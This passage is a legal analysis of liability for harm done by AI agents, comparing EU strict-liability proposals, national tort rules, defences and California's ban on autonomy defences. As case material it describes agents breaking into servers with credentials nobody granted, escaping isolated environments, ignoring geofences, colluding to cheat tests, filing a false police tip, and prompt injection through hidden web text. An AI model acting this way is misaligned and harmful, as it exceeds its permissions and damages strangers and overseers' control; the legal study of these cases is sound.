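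Rossi and Morales (2026) report in *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* that France and Spain had not begun implementing the Directive by the end of 2025. Italy's parliament had authorised its government to legislate, but no draft was public in January 2026. The French government presented a bill on 25 November 2026 to adapt French law to EU rules in several fields, including consumer law. Parliament has not yet adopted the previous bill of this kind, according to ActuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*. If France relies on the new bill for product liability, it will miss the deadline.

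A victim in a country that is late in transposing the directive cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording permits, and a victim who loses out may be able to claim damages from the state. French judges could interpret the existing code to cover software, because its definition of a product covers any movable property, and in 1998 the justice minister told parliament that this included software. But they could hardly read the directive's detailed presumptions into a code that does not contain them. Until France legislates, a passer-by in Lyon would probably do better to sue the courier company as the robot's custodian than to sue the manufacturer.

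## Proposals for strict liability of AI operators

The wholesaler in the server case and the competitor in the false report case have no claim under product liability. Strict liability under most civil codes does not cover software that does not control a machine. A legislature could close both gaps by making whoever runs an AI agent pay for the harm it causes, even without proof of carelessness or a defect.

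None of the three designs for strict operator liability described here is law. In 2019 the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended strict liability for some operators. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) turned the idea into a draft regulation of fifteen articles, which Wendehorst considers more mature than Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots. Parliament's research service recommended strict liability again in September 2024, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. In July 2025 Bertolini proposed a simpler version, with a single liable operator, in his study for Parliament's legal affairs committee.

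| | 2019 report | 2020 draft | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is strictly liable | The operator with more control over the risk | All operators, except backend operators that product liability law covers | A single operator, or the provider and the deployer, each for its own activity |
| For which systems | Those that may typically cause significant harm, mainly in public spaces | Those listed in an annex, which Parliament left blank | High-risk systems under Article 6 of the AI Act |
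| For which damage | The same as under existing strict liability rules, so usually injury and property damage | Injury, property damage, and significant immaterial harm that leads to a verifiable economic loss | No limits at EU level |
| What the victim must prove | Damage, causation, and which operator had more control | Damage, causation, and that the system is on the list | Damage, causation, and that the system is high-risk |
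| Rule for other systems | Fault, or the same liability as for a human helper | Presumed fault | Existing national law and product liability |

### Control and benefit

Civil codes usually impose strict liability on an owner, keeper or custodian. The Expert Group did not find these terms helpful for AI and preferred "operator", a term based on control and benefit. Control can range from switching a system on to setting a robot's next tasks. The benefit may be a fee or the data that the system generates.

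The group discussed at length whether the producer should be strictly liable instead. Once machines do the driving, technical failures will cause most accidents, and the producer can prevent these most cheaply. But the owner decides when, where and why to use the machine. If producers had to insure the risk, they would pass the premiums on to owners through the price. The concept of an operator allows either answer, because both the producer and the owner can qualify.

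The group therefore distinguished two kinds of operator. The frontend operator is the person who mainly decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it. The backend operator continuously defines its features and provides essential support. An owner who decides to take a self-driving car shopping is its frontend operator, and the company that keeps updating the car's maps and software is its backend operator. A company that sells rides in its own self-driving cars is both.

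In the server case, the software firm is the frontend operator, since it chose the task and the agent's permissions. The model provider is a backend operator if it hosts the model and keeps updating it. An agent builder that keeps updating the scaffolding is probably a backend operator too. But a developer that only publishes its model's weights for download is not an operator, even though its training shaped the agent as much as a hosting provider's would.

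The European Parliament adopted both terms and would hold the operators jointly liable. The Expert Group would make only the operator with more control strictly liable, but it is hard to say which operator of an AI agent has more control. The group observed that as systems become more autonomous, updating the algorithms may matter more than starting the machine, which suggests that the model provider has more control. The provider did have more control over the agent's tendency to break into servers, but the software firm, which left the agent running over a weekend with open internet access, had more control over which servers it could reach.

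A wholesaler that sued the wrong operator would lose. To avoid this uncertainty, the group wanted legislatures to specify in advance which operator is liable. For highly automated cars, this could be the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register. AI agents have no such register, but a statute could name the business on whose behalf the agent was running.

### Backend operators that are also producers

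Under Article 3(d) of Parliament's draft, backend operators count as operators only if product liability law does not already cover their liability. Article 11 adds that product liability law should apply to a backend operator that is also a producer. In 2020 this exception seemed fairly narrow, because lawyers still disagreed about whether software was a product. The 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, so the exception would now apply to nearly every company that develops and hosts a model for others.

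This matters to the wholesaler because the directive gives companies no claim. The wholesaler could argue that the model provider's liability is not "already covered" if the directive excludes the loss. The wording of Article 3(d) allows this reading, but the only test in Article 11 is whether the backend operator is a producer. Zech (2022), in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, also finds that the draft does not conclusively settle manufacturers' responsibility.

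If the producer is the frontend operator or the only operator, the priority is reversed and the draft regulation prevails over product liability law. OpenAI was running its own agents when they entered Hugging Face's systems, so it would have been liable as an operator whether or not those agents had been on the market. This would close much of the gap that product liability law leaves for tests before release. The draft also seems to apply to harm anywhere in the Union, so it could cover a test in California that caused harm in a member state.

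As a result, a model provider would face different liability regimes depending on whether it ran an agent itself or hosted the same agent for a customer. This difference is hard to justify to a victim who loses the same records in either case.

### Listed systems and presumed fault

The European Parliament defined high risk as a significant potential of an autonomous system to cause random harm beyond what people can reasonably expect. According to the preamble, most of the people such a system may affect are unknown when it starts, like those in a public square, whereas a surgical patient has usually consented to its use beforehand. An agent with internet access fits the preamble's description quite well, since whoever started the coding agent on Friday evening could not have known that it would affect the wholesaler.

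Article 4 would make operators strictly liable only if the annex lists the type of system. The Commission would review the annex at least every six months with the help of a technical committee, and each change would take effect six months after adoption. The list of critical sectors could change only once a year.

The annex works well for systems with a typical use, but a general-purpose agent may repair a database and screen job applicants on the same day. If the annex listed recruitment, the operator would be strictly liable only for harm caused by the screening. Misalignment makes the problem worse, because a list of dangerous uses is a poor guide to the danger of an agent that may do something its user never asked for. In the server case, the task was harmless, but the agent caused damage by using means unrelated to repairing a data import.

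The draft's definition of "autonomous" could also exclude some agents that cause harm. It requires that a system not be limited to its predetermined instructions but still be directed at the goal it was given. All three test cases fit, because each agent was pursuing its assigned goal by unwanted means. An agent that sabotaged its task to protect another model might not fit, though a court would probably look at how the system normally works.

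For systems outside the annex, Article 8 presumes that the operator was at fault. The operator can avoid liability by proving that someone activated the system without its knowledge, although it had taken all reasonable and necessary measures to prevent this. Otherwise it must prove that it did all of the following:

- selected a suitable system for the task;
- put it into operation properly;
- monitored its activities;
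- regularly installed all available updates.

An operator cannot escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. If a third party interfered with the system and is untraceable or has no money, the operator must still pay. This could help people harmed by agents that accept instructions from strangers.

Under Article 8, the wholesaler would not have to prove what the software firm did wrong. But the preamble makes it fairly easy for a diligent operator to avoid liability. Under the preamble, courts should presume careful selection if the operator chose a certified system, and careful monitoring if it regularly watched the system and told the manufacturer about possible irregularities. An operator that did all this would owe nothing for a misaligned act, so the victim would bear the loss, as under ordinary fault liability.

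The duty to install every update is also awkward for agents, because a careful firm might delay a new version of a model to check it first and could then lose its defence under Article 8.

### One address for claims

Bertolini approves of strict liability in Parliament's draft but thinks it lets too many parties count as operators. After an accident involving an automated car, these might include the manufacturer, the mechanic, the network provider and the company behind a connected road system.

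He illustrates the problem with a driver who has lost both arms and uses a bionic prosthesis that reads nerve signals. The driver leaves the road and dies. The driver may have made a mistake, the prosthesis may have misread a signal, someone may have maintained it badly, or some of these causes may have combined. Joint liability does not solve the problem, because it presupposes that each defendant is at least partly liable, and nobody knows whether that is true. If the law instead held every operator liable for every accident, each would have to insure against the same loss.

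Bertolini would give the victim one defendant. Among the parties that controlled the system and used it to provide a product or service, this would be the last one to come into contact with the victim. That operator would pay and could then seek recourse from others. However, he prefers a variant based on the AI Act's definitions, in which provider and deployer are both strictly liable, but each only for its own activity. The provider pays if the victim was using a product sold under the provider's name, and the deployer pays if another business was using the system professionally when the harm occurred.

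This would work reasonably well for victims who are strangers to the deployer. The wholesaler would sue the software firm without having to investigate whether the model, the scaffolding or the permissions caused the break-in. If a private person had been running the agent at home, there would be no deployer, because the AI Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use, and the claim would have to be against a provider. That is sensible, since few consumers could pay for a company's lost data. But the agent builder and the model provider might both qualify as providers, and the victim has bought nothing from either.

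Holding a single operator liable does not help a victim who cannot find out whose agent caused the damage. Bertolini assumes that the victim dealt with a provider or deployer and so knows which one, but the wholesaler dealt with neither and would still need records linking the break-in to the software firm.

Bertolini would apply strict liability only to high-risk systems as defined in Article 6 of the AI Act. He criticizes that definition, arguing that its categories do not reflect any measured level of risk and that providers can document their own view that a system is not high-risk without any authority giving a final ruling. He would add a certification procedure so that courts in different countries do not classify the same system differently.

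He rejects a separate regime for all other AI, such as the presumed fault in Parliament's draft. He argues that the legal definition of AI is so broad that it could include a smart toothbrush, and that as AI spreads, such a regime could gradually replace most of national tort law. The concern is reasonable, but his proposal would do nothing for victims of an agent outside Article 6.

### The three cases under the proposals

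All three designs are most useful in the robot case. The Expert Group thought strict liability suitable for objects of a minimum weight, moving at a minimum speed, where outsiders may be at risk. In its example, a faulty sensor causes a factory robot to leave the building and run into a passer-by. The passer-by should receive compensation without proving fault, even if the rules on motor vehicles do not apply. The same would hold for the delivery robot, whose sensors worked but whose planning agent was misaligned. In Germany, such liability could fill the gap for vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h. The passer-by would still have to find out whether the courier company or the manufacturer had more control, unless the legislature had already decided this.

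Under Parliament's draft, the courier company's liability depends on whether the annex lists the robot. A robot that moves among strangers on a station forecourt is an obvious candidate. If it is listed, the company is liable up to a cap, even if it had installed a working geofence. Otherwise, the company can try to avoid liability by proving that it took all the precautions in Article 8.

A French passer-by could receive less compensation if the robot is listed as dangerous than if it is not. For listed systems, the regulation prevails over conflicting national rules on strict liability, so it might displace the French rule on things in a person's custody, which does not cap compensation. The draft mentions compensation for medical costs and lost earnings, but not for pain. For unlisted systems, the preamble leaves stricter national law in force.

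Bertolini avoids this problem by limiting neither the kinds nor the amount of recoverable damage. But his rule applies only if the robot is high-risk under the AI Act, which is uncertain because the 2026 amendments may exclude a route planner from the definition of a safety component. If the robot qualifies, the passer-by has an easy claim against the courier company as deployer.

In the server case, probably none of the three designs would make the software firm strictly liable. A coding agent has no weight or speed, and the Expert Group limited its proposal to physical objects, though only "for the time being". One could argue that the internet is now a public space in which agents meet strangers. However, the group wanted strict liability for new technologies because they resemble existing dangers, and existing strict liability rarely covers harm without physical damage. Bertolini's rule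 would apply only if the AI Act came to treat such agents as high-risk.

Parliament's draft would help the wholesaler more, even if the annex did not list coding agents. The software firm would have to prove that it had monitored the agent, which would be hard because it left the agent alone for a weekend. The wholesaler would still have to show that the draft covers its kind of loss. The draft protects companies' property but does not specify whether stored data are property, so the outcome in a German court might still depend on who owned the disk.

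The competitor in the false report case could rely on the draft's category of significant immaterial harm. The preamble describes this as considerable detriment and an objective impairment of the victim's personal interests, with an economic loss that a court can calculate from past revenues. A damaged business reputation fits fairly well, and the competitor can prove its €80,000 loss from earlier sales. The main doubt is whether a company has "personal interests". The appliance seller could not easily prove that it had monitored its agent's messages, because it read none of them. A factory idled by a power cut would probably not qualify for significant immaterial harm, because it has lost money without an impairment of personal interests.

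The Expert Group's proposal would give the competitor no strict liability claim, because the competitor's loss is purely financial. The Expert Group's proposal to extend the rules on liability for helpers would be more useful to the competitor. Bertolini would not exclude the loss, but an agent that sells kettles is unlikely to be high-risk.

### A general clause or separate sectors

Wagner (2021), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence: A Proposal of the European Parliament*, objects to a general clause on AI that depends on a list. He would prefer separate strict liability rules for each sector, as legislatures have traditionally enacted for railways, cars and aircraft.

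There is a good argument for his view. Article 4 applies to nothing until somebody fills in the annex, although it looks like a general rule for dangerous AI. Parliament and the member states would thus leave the most important decision about strict liability largely to the Commission. The list would also depend on the technology rather than the danger. If one courier company used AI to steer its robots and another employed remote drivers, only the robots steered by AI would come under the regulation, even if all the robots weighed the same and could cause the same injuries. A statute on delivery robots could treat both alike and set a suitable minimum speed. That would fit the Expert Group's principle that comparable risks should have similar liability regimes.

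Bertolini agrees with much of this. He would prefer to define classes of AI by their technical features and field of use, and regulate only those that need it. He expects lawmakers eventually to return to regulating medicine, traffic and financial markets separately, taking account of AI in each. The main disadvantage is that many separate laws take time and money. He accepts the AI Act's high-risk category as a compromise because the EU has already built its AI legislation around it.

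But Bertolini disagrees with Wagner and thinks strict operator liability would be clear and simple to apply, because the victim need not prove a defect or carelessness. He also thinks that an explicit annex, where a company can look up whether its system is listed, might have given more certainty than Article 6 of the AI Act, which requires complex assessments.

Sector-specific rules suit the delivery robot better than the coding agent. A software firm was running the coding agent for one client when the agent damaged the records of a wholesaler in a different trade. Rules for the software industry might cover the firm's clients, and rules for wholesalers might cover their warehouses, but neither would be likely to cover this damage. Bertolini's approach allows a separate class for agents that can act on other people's computers, though the legislature would then have to decide which agents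 belong in it.

### What else could trigger strict liability

One possible trigger for strict liability is the degree of autonomy, which the European Parliament included among its criteria for high risk. Autonomy is central to the problem because a person who approves each step can stop a harmful one. But it is hard to measure, and an operator could appear to reduce it by having an employee click "approve" hundreds of times a day. It is also a poor guide to the possible damage, since an agent that sorts holiday photographs unattended for a month is highly autonomous but almost harmless to strangers.

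Capability is easier to measure, because developers already test how well their models can carry out cyberattacks. The AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. A capability threshold would suit a rule for model providers, who know the test results and choose what to release. It would suit deployers less well, and legislatures would have to keep revising it as models improved. Weaker models can also harm outsiders. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not Anthropic's most capable model, submitted the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

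An agent's permissions are probably the best trigger for a deployer's strict liability, although none of the three designs uses them this way. A statute could impose strict liability on anyone who runs an agent that can, without approval for each step, execute code on a computer with open internet access, send messages to outsiders or steer a machine among people. This rule would cover all three test cases. A deployer can check these permissions before starting the agent, an insurer can ask about them, and a court can usually find them in the logs. A deployer could avoid strict liability by restricting them.

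If this trigger covered only the permissions an agent was formally given, it would miss some of the most serious cases. Agents sometimes obtain access that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's did when they left their isolated environment, so the rule should also cover access that an agent obtains for itself. The trigger would also cover many harmless office assistants, because they can send emails to outsiders. The statute would therefore need a minimum amount of damage or an exception for low-risk uses, and every exception would bring back some of the uncertainty of a list.

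Under paragraph 21 of Parliament's 2020 resolution, the operator of an AI system that has not yet been assessed and is not in the annex should also be strictly liable if the system causes repeated incidents with serious harm or damage. The Commission would then consider adding the system to the annex, and any listing would apply retroactively from the first proven incident that caused serious harm. This trigger suits misalignment better than a list of uses, because nobody has to predict what the system will do. But Parliament did not include it in the articles of the draft regulation.

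To apply paragraph 21 to agents, a court would have to decide what counts as one system. If each version of a model is a separate system, the incident count restarts whenever the provider releases a new version, which may be every few months. If everything built on the same model is one system, a careful courier company could become strictly liable because of what a coding agent did elsewhere. Somebody would also have to count the incidents, and several of the companies affected in 2026 did not know about theirs. The first operator could also have to pay for a liability that did not exist when it bought its insurance.

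Incidents would work better as a supplement to permissions in deciding which agents fall under strict liability. Operators of agents with extensive permissions would be strictly liable from the start, and the Commission could add a type of agent with fewer permissions once agents of that type had repeatedly harmed outsiders. If these additions applied only to later accidents, the first victims could not rely on strict liability, but operators could insure themselves or switch to a different agent.

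## Unforeseeable behaviour and other defences

Whichever of these rules applies, a firm whose agent has harmed a stranger will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. This argument has four different legal meanings. In a fault claim, it means that no reasonable operator would have guarded against the harm. In a dispute about causation, it means that the harm is too remote from the defendant's conduct. Under strict liability, it helps only as part of a plea of force majeure, which also requires that the event was irresistible and, in most countries, that it had an external cause. A manufacturer that makes the argument must prove that existing scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

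All four arguments depend on how precisely the court describes what happened. Nobody could have predicted that the coding agent would enter this wholesaler's server on a Friday night and delete its order records. It was much easier to predict that an agent with open internet access might use login details that nobody had given it. If courts required foresight of the exact act, operators would nearly always escape liability, because people use agents so that they don't have to specify each step. But the defence would never succeed if it were enough to foresee that AI might do some harm. Courts have faced the same choice in cases about diseases, bottles and airbags, and have mostly asked whether the kind of danger was foreseeable.

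### What a careful operator could foresee

German judges consider harm foreseeable if a careful person could have expected an injury of that general kind, even if they could not have expected how it came about. Under section 823(1), only the injury to the protected interest has to be foreseeable, not the losses that follow from it. A wholesaler that owned its server would have to show that the software firm could have foreseen damage to other people's data, but not that it could have foreseen €120,000 in lost profit.

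The Dutch Supreme Court went further in 1993, in a case about a shipyard worker named Cijsouw who had died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. When he breathed in asbestos dust, employers knew that it caused the lung disease asbestosis but did not yet know about mesothelioma. The court held that an employer that had not taken the precautions required against the known danger could also be liable for the unknown one, if this failure had considerably increased the risk.

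By analogy, a firm that should have restricted an agent's internet access for ordinary security reasons could not avoid liability just because the agent caused harm in a way nobody had seen before. A court might not extend the judgment this far, because an employer owes its workers a greater duty of care than a firm owes a stranger. But the reasoning suits AI agents well, because the same few restrictions protect against many failures.

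In the robot case, the courier company can hardly say that it did not foresee a robot on the station forecourt, since its standing instructions forbade that. A better argument would be that it could not foresee the agent disobeying. This would have been a fair point a few years ago, but by the end of 2026 the leading developers had disclosed that their own agents sometimes got round restrictions to finish a task.

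These disclosures count more against some defendants than others, because fault depends on what a careful member of the defendant's trade should know. A software firm that sells work done by coding agents should read what the model's provider publishes about those agents. A seller of kitchen appliances does not have to follow AI research, but it should at least read the warnings in the agent's instructions.

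Defendants can make a better argument from how agents behave. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, describe this behaviour as stochastic, dynamic and adaptive, meaning it depends partly on chance, changes as the user interacts with the agent, and adjusts to new contexts. An agent may do the same task well a thousand times and badly once. A deployer could argue that it knew the agent might fail but could not tell from this which precaution to take.

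Unforeseeability would be a good defence if the victim complained that the firm had not blocked one specific command, but it is a poor one if the firm could have limited what the agent was able to reach, because such a limit works whatever the agent does. Mukherjee and Chang do not think that unpredictability should excuse anyone. They would replace the search for causes in such cases with strict or no-fault liability for particular sectors and enterprises.

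### Remoteness

A careless defendant can still argue that the harm was too unusual a result of its carelessness. In Germany, a cause is "adequate" if it could generally produce this kind of result, not only in very peculiar circumstances that people would ordinarily disregard. Since 1951 the Federal Court of Justice has judged this from the viewpoint of an optimal observer, who knows everything the best-informed person could have known at the time, plus anything else the defendant knew. This observer knows more than a reasonable operator, so adequacy rarely defeats a claim against a defendant who was at fault.

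German judges also consider whether the duty the defendant broke was meant to prevent this sort of harm. Firms should limit an agent's internet access partly to prevent break-ins, so the wholesaler's loss falls within that duty's purpose.

Article 6:98 of the Dutch code is more flexible. The court decides whether it can reasonably attribute the loss to the defendant, given the nature of the liability and of the damage. Foreseeability is only one factor. Dutch judges attribute personal injury more readily than financial loss, especially after the breach of a safety rule. The passer-by could probably claim for a rare complication in hospital. The wholesaler might have more difficulty claiming for an exceptionally valuable contract that one customer cancelled because of the lost records.

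The French Civil Code limits compensation to foreseeable loss only in contract cases. Outside contract, the loss must follow directly from the fault, but the defendant is liable even if the loss was unexpectedly large. Book 6 of the Belgian Civil Code releases a defendant if the causal link is so remote that attributing the damage to the defendant would be manifestly unreasonable, and judges may consider how unforeseeable the damage was.

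A defendant might also argue that the agent's own decision broke the causal link. If a human hacker had freely decided to enter the wholesaler's server, a court might treat that decision as the real cause. The argument is much weaker here because the software firm started the agent and gave it the access it used. The firm also bought the agent for its ability to choose its own steps, so the firm can hardly call one of those choices an outside interruption.

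The argument is more plausible when the causal chain is longer, as with the security company whose scanner installed the malicious package in Anthropic's incident. But automatic installation of public packages is common, and an optimal observer would have known that.

### Force majeure and the agent's own act

Strict liability does not depend on what the defendant could have foreseen. To rely on force majeure, the defendant must show that it could neither foresee nor prevent the event. In 2006, the French Court of Cassation accepted this defence in a case where a woman had thrown herself against a Paris metro train, because the transport company could not have foreseen or prevented what she did.

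For the keeper of a German motor vehicle, the event must come from outside the vehicle's operation, through natural forces or the acts of third parties. It must be unforeseeable and impossible to prevent even with the utmost reasonable care. German judges add that it must not be so frequent that the keeper has to accept it. This last condition could matter for attacks on AI agents, which are external but increasingly common.

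An agent's own act will almost never count as an external cause. French judges have long refused to treat a hidden defect in a thing as external, even if its custodian could not have found it. A car owner whose brakes fail without warning is still liable to the person the car hits. Until 2002, the keeper of a vehicle in Germany could escape liability for an unavoidable accident, but not if the vehicle's equipment had failed. A misaligned tendency is part of the agent in much the same way as a brake defect is part of the car.

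A deployer could reply that the agent's tendency came from outside the firm, because the model provider created it in training and perhaps introduced it overnight with an update. But a vehicle's brakes also come from another firm, and when they fail, the vehicle's custodian still has to pay the victim and can then seek recourse from the manufacturer.

European law on air travel offers deployers slightly more help. Airlines do not owe passengers fixed compensation for a cancelled flight if the cause was an extraordinary circumstance. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that technical problems do not normally qualify, because dealing with them is part of running an airline. In 2015 it applied this rule even to parts that had failed early and without warning. But in the 2008 judgment it suggested an exception for hidden manufacturing defects that the manufacturer or an authority reveals in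 aircraft already in service.

A deployer would gain little from comparing this exception to a provider's announcement that every copy of a model has a dangerous tendency. The exception protects an airline that grounds its planes for safety, but a deployer that stopped its agents after such an announcement would not have harmed a stranger in the first place.

The European Parliament's 2020 draft also frees operators from liability in cases of force majeure but does not define the term. In other fields, EU judges usually require abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances that were beyond the defendant's control and whose consequences it could not have avoided despite all due care. The articles that allow this defence also prevent operators from relying on the system's autonomy, so the argument that a misaligned agent is by definition beyond its operator's control should fail.

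### The development risk defence

Under Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The directive kept this defence from its 1985 predecessor. It is a compromise, since lawmakers wanted manufacturers to be liable for defects even when they were not at fault, but feared that liability for undiscoverable dangers would discourage new products.

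The leading judgment is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). A British statute gave producers a defence if a maker of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence. The court dismissed the case because it saw no proof that British judges would misapply the directive, but it defined the defence narrowly. Neither the usual practice in the industry nor what the particular producer actually knew matters. The producer has to prove that even the most advanced knowledge at the time was not enough to discover the defect, though only knowledge that was accessible counts.

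Giuseppe Tesauro, the advocate general who advised the court, illustrated accessibility with the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal. He thought it would be unfair to expect a European manufacturer to know of such work. But in his view a single scientist's warning was enough to make a risk foreseeable, even if most of the profession disagreed.

This standard is hard on AI providers. Researchers usually publish work on misalignment in English and free of charge, and they described many failures in theory before anyone observed them. A provider also has access to its own unpublished test results. It could still have a defence if only a competitor knew about the problem, because it has no access to the competitor's secret results.

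#### Bottles, airbags and new versions of a model

The 1997 judgment did not decide whether the exact defect must have been discoverable or only the kind of danger. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) has answered this question in three cases.

In BGH (1995), a nine-year-old girl was fetching mineral water from her parents' cellar when a bottle exploded and seriously injured her left eye. The bottling company refilled about 15,000 returnable bottles an hour and inspected them by eye, with a beam of light and under pressure. The lower courts dismissed the claim because they thought the bottle had a hairline crack that no inspection could reliably have found.

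The BGH disagreed. People had long known that such bottles could explode, so the danger was not a development risk, even if nobody could have found the crack in this bottle. The defence covers only unrecognisable dangers in a product's design, not manufacturing defects in individual items. Austrian judges described the defence similarly in another exploding-bottle case, published in the legal database Jusline.

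The defence can in principle apply to a misaligned act, because the act comes from the design that all copies of the agent share. A cracked bottle is similar in that the fault may be as rare as one in a million and no test can rule it out, but the crack is a flaw in a single bottle rather than in the design.

The BGH dealt with a design danger in the case about side airbags that inflated by mistake. In May 1999 the carmaker had recalled an earlier model to install changed control software. It then put a further revised version into its new cars, believing this had solved the problem. The driver of one of these cars said he had suffered a stroke after its airbags went off.

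According to the BGH's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), a court must consider whether anyone could have recognised the chosen design's general risk of failure, rather than the specific defect. The carmaker knew about this risk, and its mistaken belief that new software had removed it was no defence.

AI providers do something similar when they release a new version of a model. Suppose a provider finds that its model breaks into other people's systems and trains the next version not to do so. If the new version still does it in situations the provider did not test, the provider knew about the danger and only overestimated how well its solution worked.

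Passing a safety test does not establish the defence either. In the BGH's *Produkthaftung* (2013), a small water heater exploded and injured its buyer. The importer relied on a German safety mark and on a later spot check that had found no fault. The court held that an inspector's failure to notice a danger does not prove that nobody could have recognised it. The same would apply to an AI model that had passed an outside evaluation. However, the BGH overturned the judgment against the importer, partly because a merely theoretical possibility of an explosion is not a defect. A provider could use this against a claimant who relied only on research about what models might do.

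#### A new failure in a new model

The manufacturer in the robot case would lose this argument under the German approach, because its agent ignored a boundary to finish a task on time and developers have published evidence of such behaviour. The 2024 directive applies only to products launched after the main disclosures of 2026, so no manufacturer it covers can claim that the general tendency was unknown at the time.

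A manufacturer has a better case if the failure is really new. Suppose a new kind of delivery robot behaves perfectly in every test. Once several hundred are working in the same city, they start blocking pedestrians to let other robots pass, and someone steps into the road and is hit by a car. Nobody has ever reported robots doing this.

The victim would answer that coordination between agents was a known danger after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents worked together. The manufacturer would reply that knowing that agents can cooperate to cheat on a test does not help anyone discover that robots may obstruct a pavement.

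The directive's wording somewhat favours the manufacturer, because the test is whether anyone could discover "the defectiveness", not whether anyone could recognise a general danger. If knowing that AI systems may pursue unintended goals were enough to defeat the defence, no provider could ever use it for a misaligned act. Lawmakers did not exclude software from the defence, though they could have.

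The German judgments also do not bind courts in other countries. In 1995 the BGH declined to refer the case to the Court of Justice, partly because it considered the question to be how far Germany had used its freedom to restrict the defence. The Court of Justice could still decide that the relevant danger must be more specific.

In the airbag case, the BGH described the danger fairly specifically, as the mistaken inflation of side airbags with electronic sensors in one series of cars, rather than as the general risk that airbags can injure people or that software contains errors. A comparable description for the robots would be that agents sharing a public space may coordinate at the expense of bystanders. If nobody had recognised that danger, and no available test would have revealed it, the manufacturer's defence should succeed.

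Such a defence would be available only briefly. The manufacturer of a robot that downloads new software keeps control over it after the sale, and the directive also takes account of knowledge that emerges during that period. Once the first city has reported the obstructed pavements, the manufacturer cannot rely on the defence for later accidents, even if its engineers have not had time to write a fix.

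Article 11 mentions knowledge at launch "or" during the period of control, so a manufacturer might claim it has to prove only one of the two. That reading makes little sense in a directive that holds manufacturers liable for failing to provide safety updates. The preamble also refers to the period of control.

#### Countries that restrict the defence

The 1985 directive allowed member states to remove this defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, as did Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the same rules. Spain removed it for medicines and food, Hungary for medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. Germany holds manufacturers of medicines liable under a separate statute without this defence. According to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2025), the German draft bill also kept an exclusion for genetic engineering. None of the narrower exclusions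 covers AI agents, so within the EU only the general Finnish and Luxembourg rules would help a victim.

Member states can keep their existing exclusions of the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of products, if these are proportionate and serve a public interest. They must notify the Commission of a new exclusion and then wait six months, unless it gives its opinion sooner. A member state could use this procedure for agents that steer machines in public places. This would mainly help the first victims of a new kind of failure, since the defence rarely affects later victims.

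### Bans on blaming the agent

Some defendants may skip foreseeability and argue that the agent acted on its own. The European Parliament tried to prevent this in its 2020 draft. Under Article 4(3), the operator of a high-risk system cannot avoid liability by arguing that it was diligent or that an autonomous activity of the system caused the harm. Under Article 8(2), operators of all other systems cannot plead autonomy either, but they can still plead diligence.

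Operators are strictly liable under Article 4, so the ban on arguing that the agent decided by itself mainly stops them from presenting the agent's choice as force majeure or as a break in the causal link. The ban achieves less under Article 8, where an operator may still argue that it chose, monitored and updated the agent properly. That will often be true if the act was unforeseeable, so an operator can still rely on unforeseeability as part of a diligence defence. Under the preamble, courts should also take into account that an operator may know little about the system's algorithms and data.

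California enacted a similar ban through AB 316. Since January 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The defendant may still raise any other defence and present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

California's ban on the autonomy defence was largely a precaution. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) notes that nobody had tested the defence in court. AI companies had instead relied on free speech, on federal protection for online platforms, or on the claimant's failure to prove negligence or a defect. Supporters wanted to settle the question early because courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability as a physical shop.

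The enacted text does not remove arguments about foreseeability or create strict liability, although TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that the bill would do both. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, also read the text as a narrow rule, and suggest that defendants rely on evidence of access controls, approval steps and testing rather than on the machine's autonomy.

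Victims have to prove more under the Californian ban than they would have under Parliament's draft. A Californian claimant still has to prove negligence or a product defect, whereas the draft combines its ban with strict liability or presumed fault. The Californian ban also lets a defendant use nearly the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. Judges may find it hard to separate this argument from the banned one, because an agent's autonomy is usually what makes it unpredictable.

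Courts applying the European civil codes probably do not need such a ban. An agent is not a person, so its act cannot replace the deployer's conduct as the cause of the harm, as another person's free decision sometimes can. An express rule might still spare the first few victims from having to argue this point at length.

### Planted instructions, careless victims and legal requirements

Sometimes a stranger is to blame. In a technique called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions where an agent will read them, for example in white text on a white web page. Suppose the page where the coding agent found the login details also contained hidden instructions for AI agents to delete old records. The software firm would say that the wholesaler should sue whoever wrote them.

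In a fault claim, the operator's liability for an attack through planted instructions depends on whether a careful firm would have guarded against it. Security researchers have warned about such instructions since 2022, so a firm that lets an agent that can delete files read any web page is taking a known risk. The attack would also rarely qualify as force majeure because, although it comes from outside the firm, it is now foreseeable.

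In French law, a thief who drives off in a car becomes its custodian. Someone who hides an instruction for an AI agent does not gain the same control over it, because the deployer can still watch the agent and stop it. The deployer is more like a driver who follows a road sign that a prankster has turned round, and who remains the custodian of his car.

Under German law, if someone uses a vehicle without the keeper's permission, the keeper is normally liable only if its own fault made this possible. Under this rule, a courier company that never changed the default password on its robots' control system would remain liable if someone used that password to take over a robot.

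Under Article 13 of the 2024 directive, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim of a defective product. Weak security can be a defect, since courts have to consider the relevant cybersecurity requirements. If the robot was defective because the manufacturer had left it open to planted instructions, the passer-by could claim full compensation from the manufacturer, even if the attacker was much more to blame.

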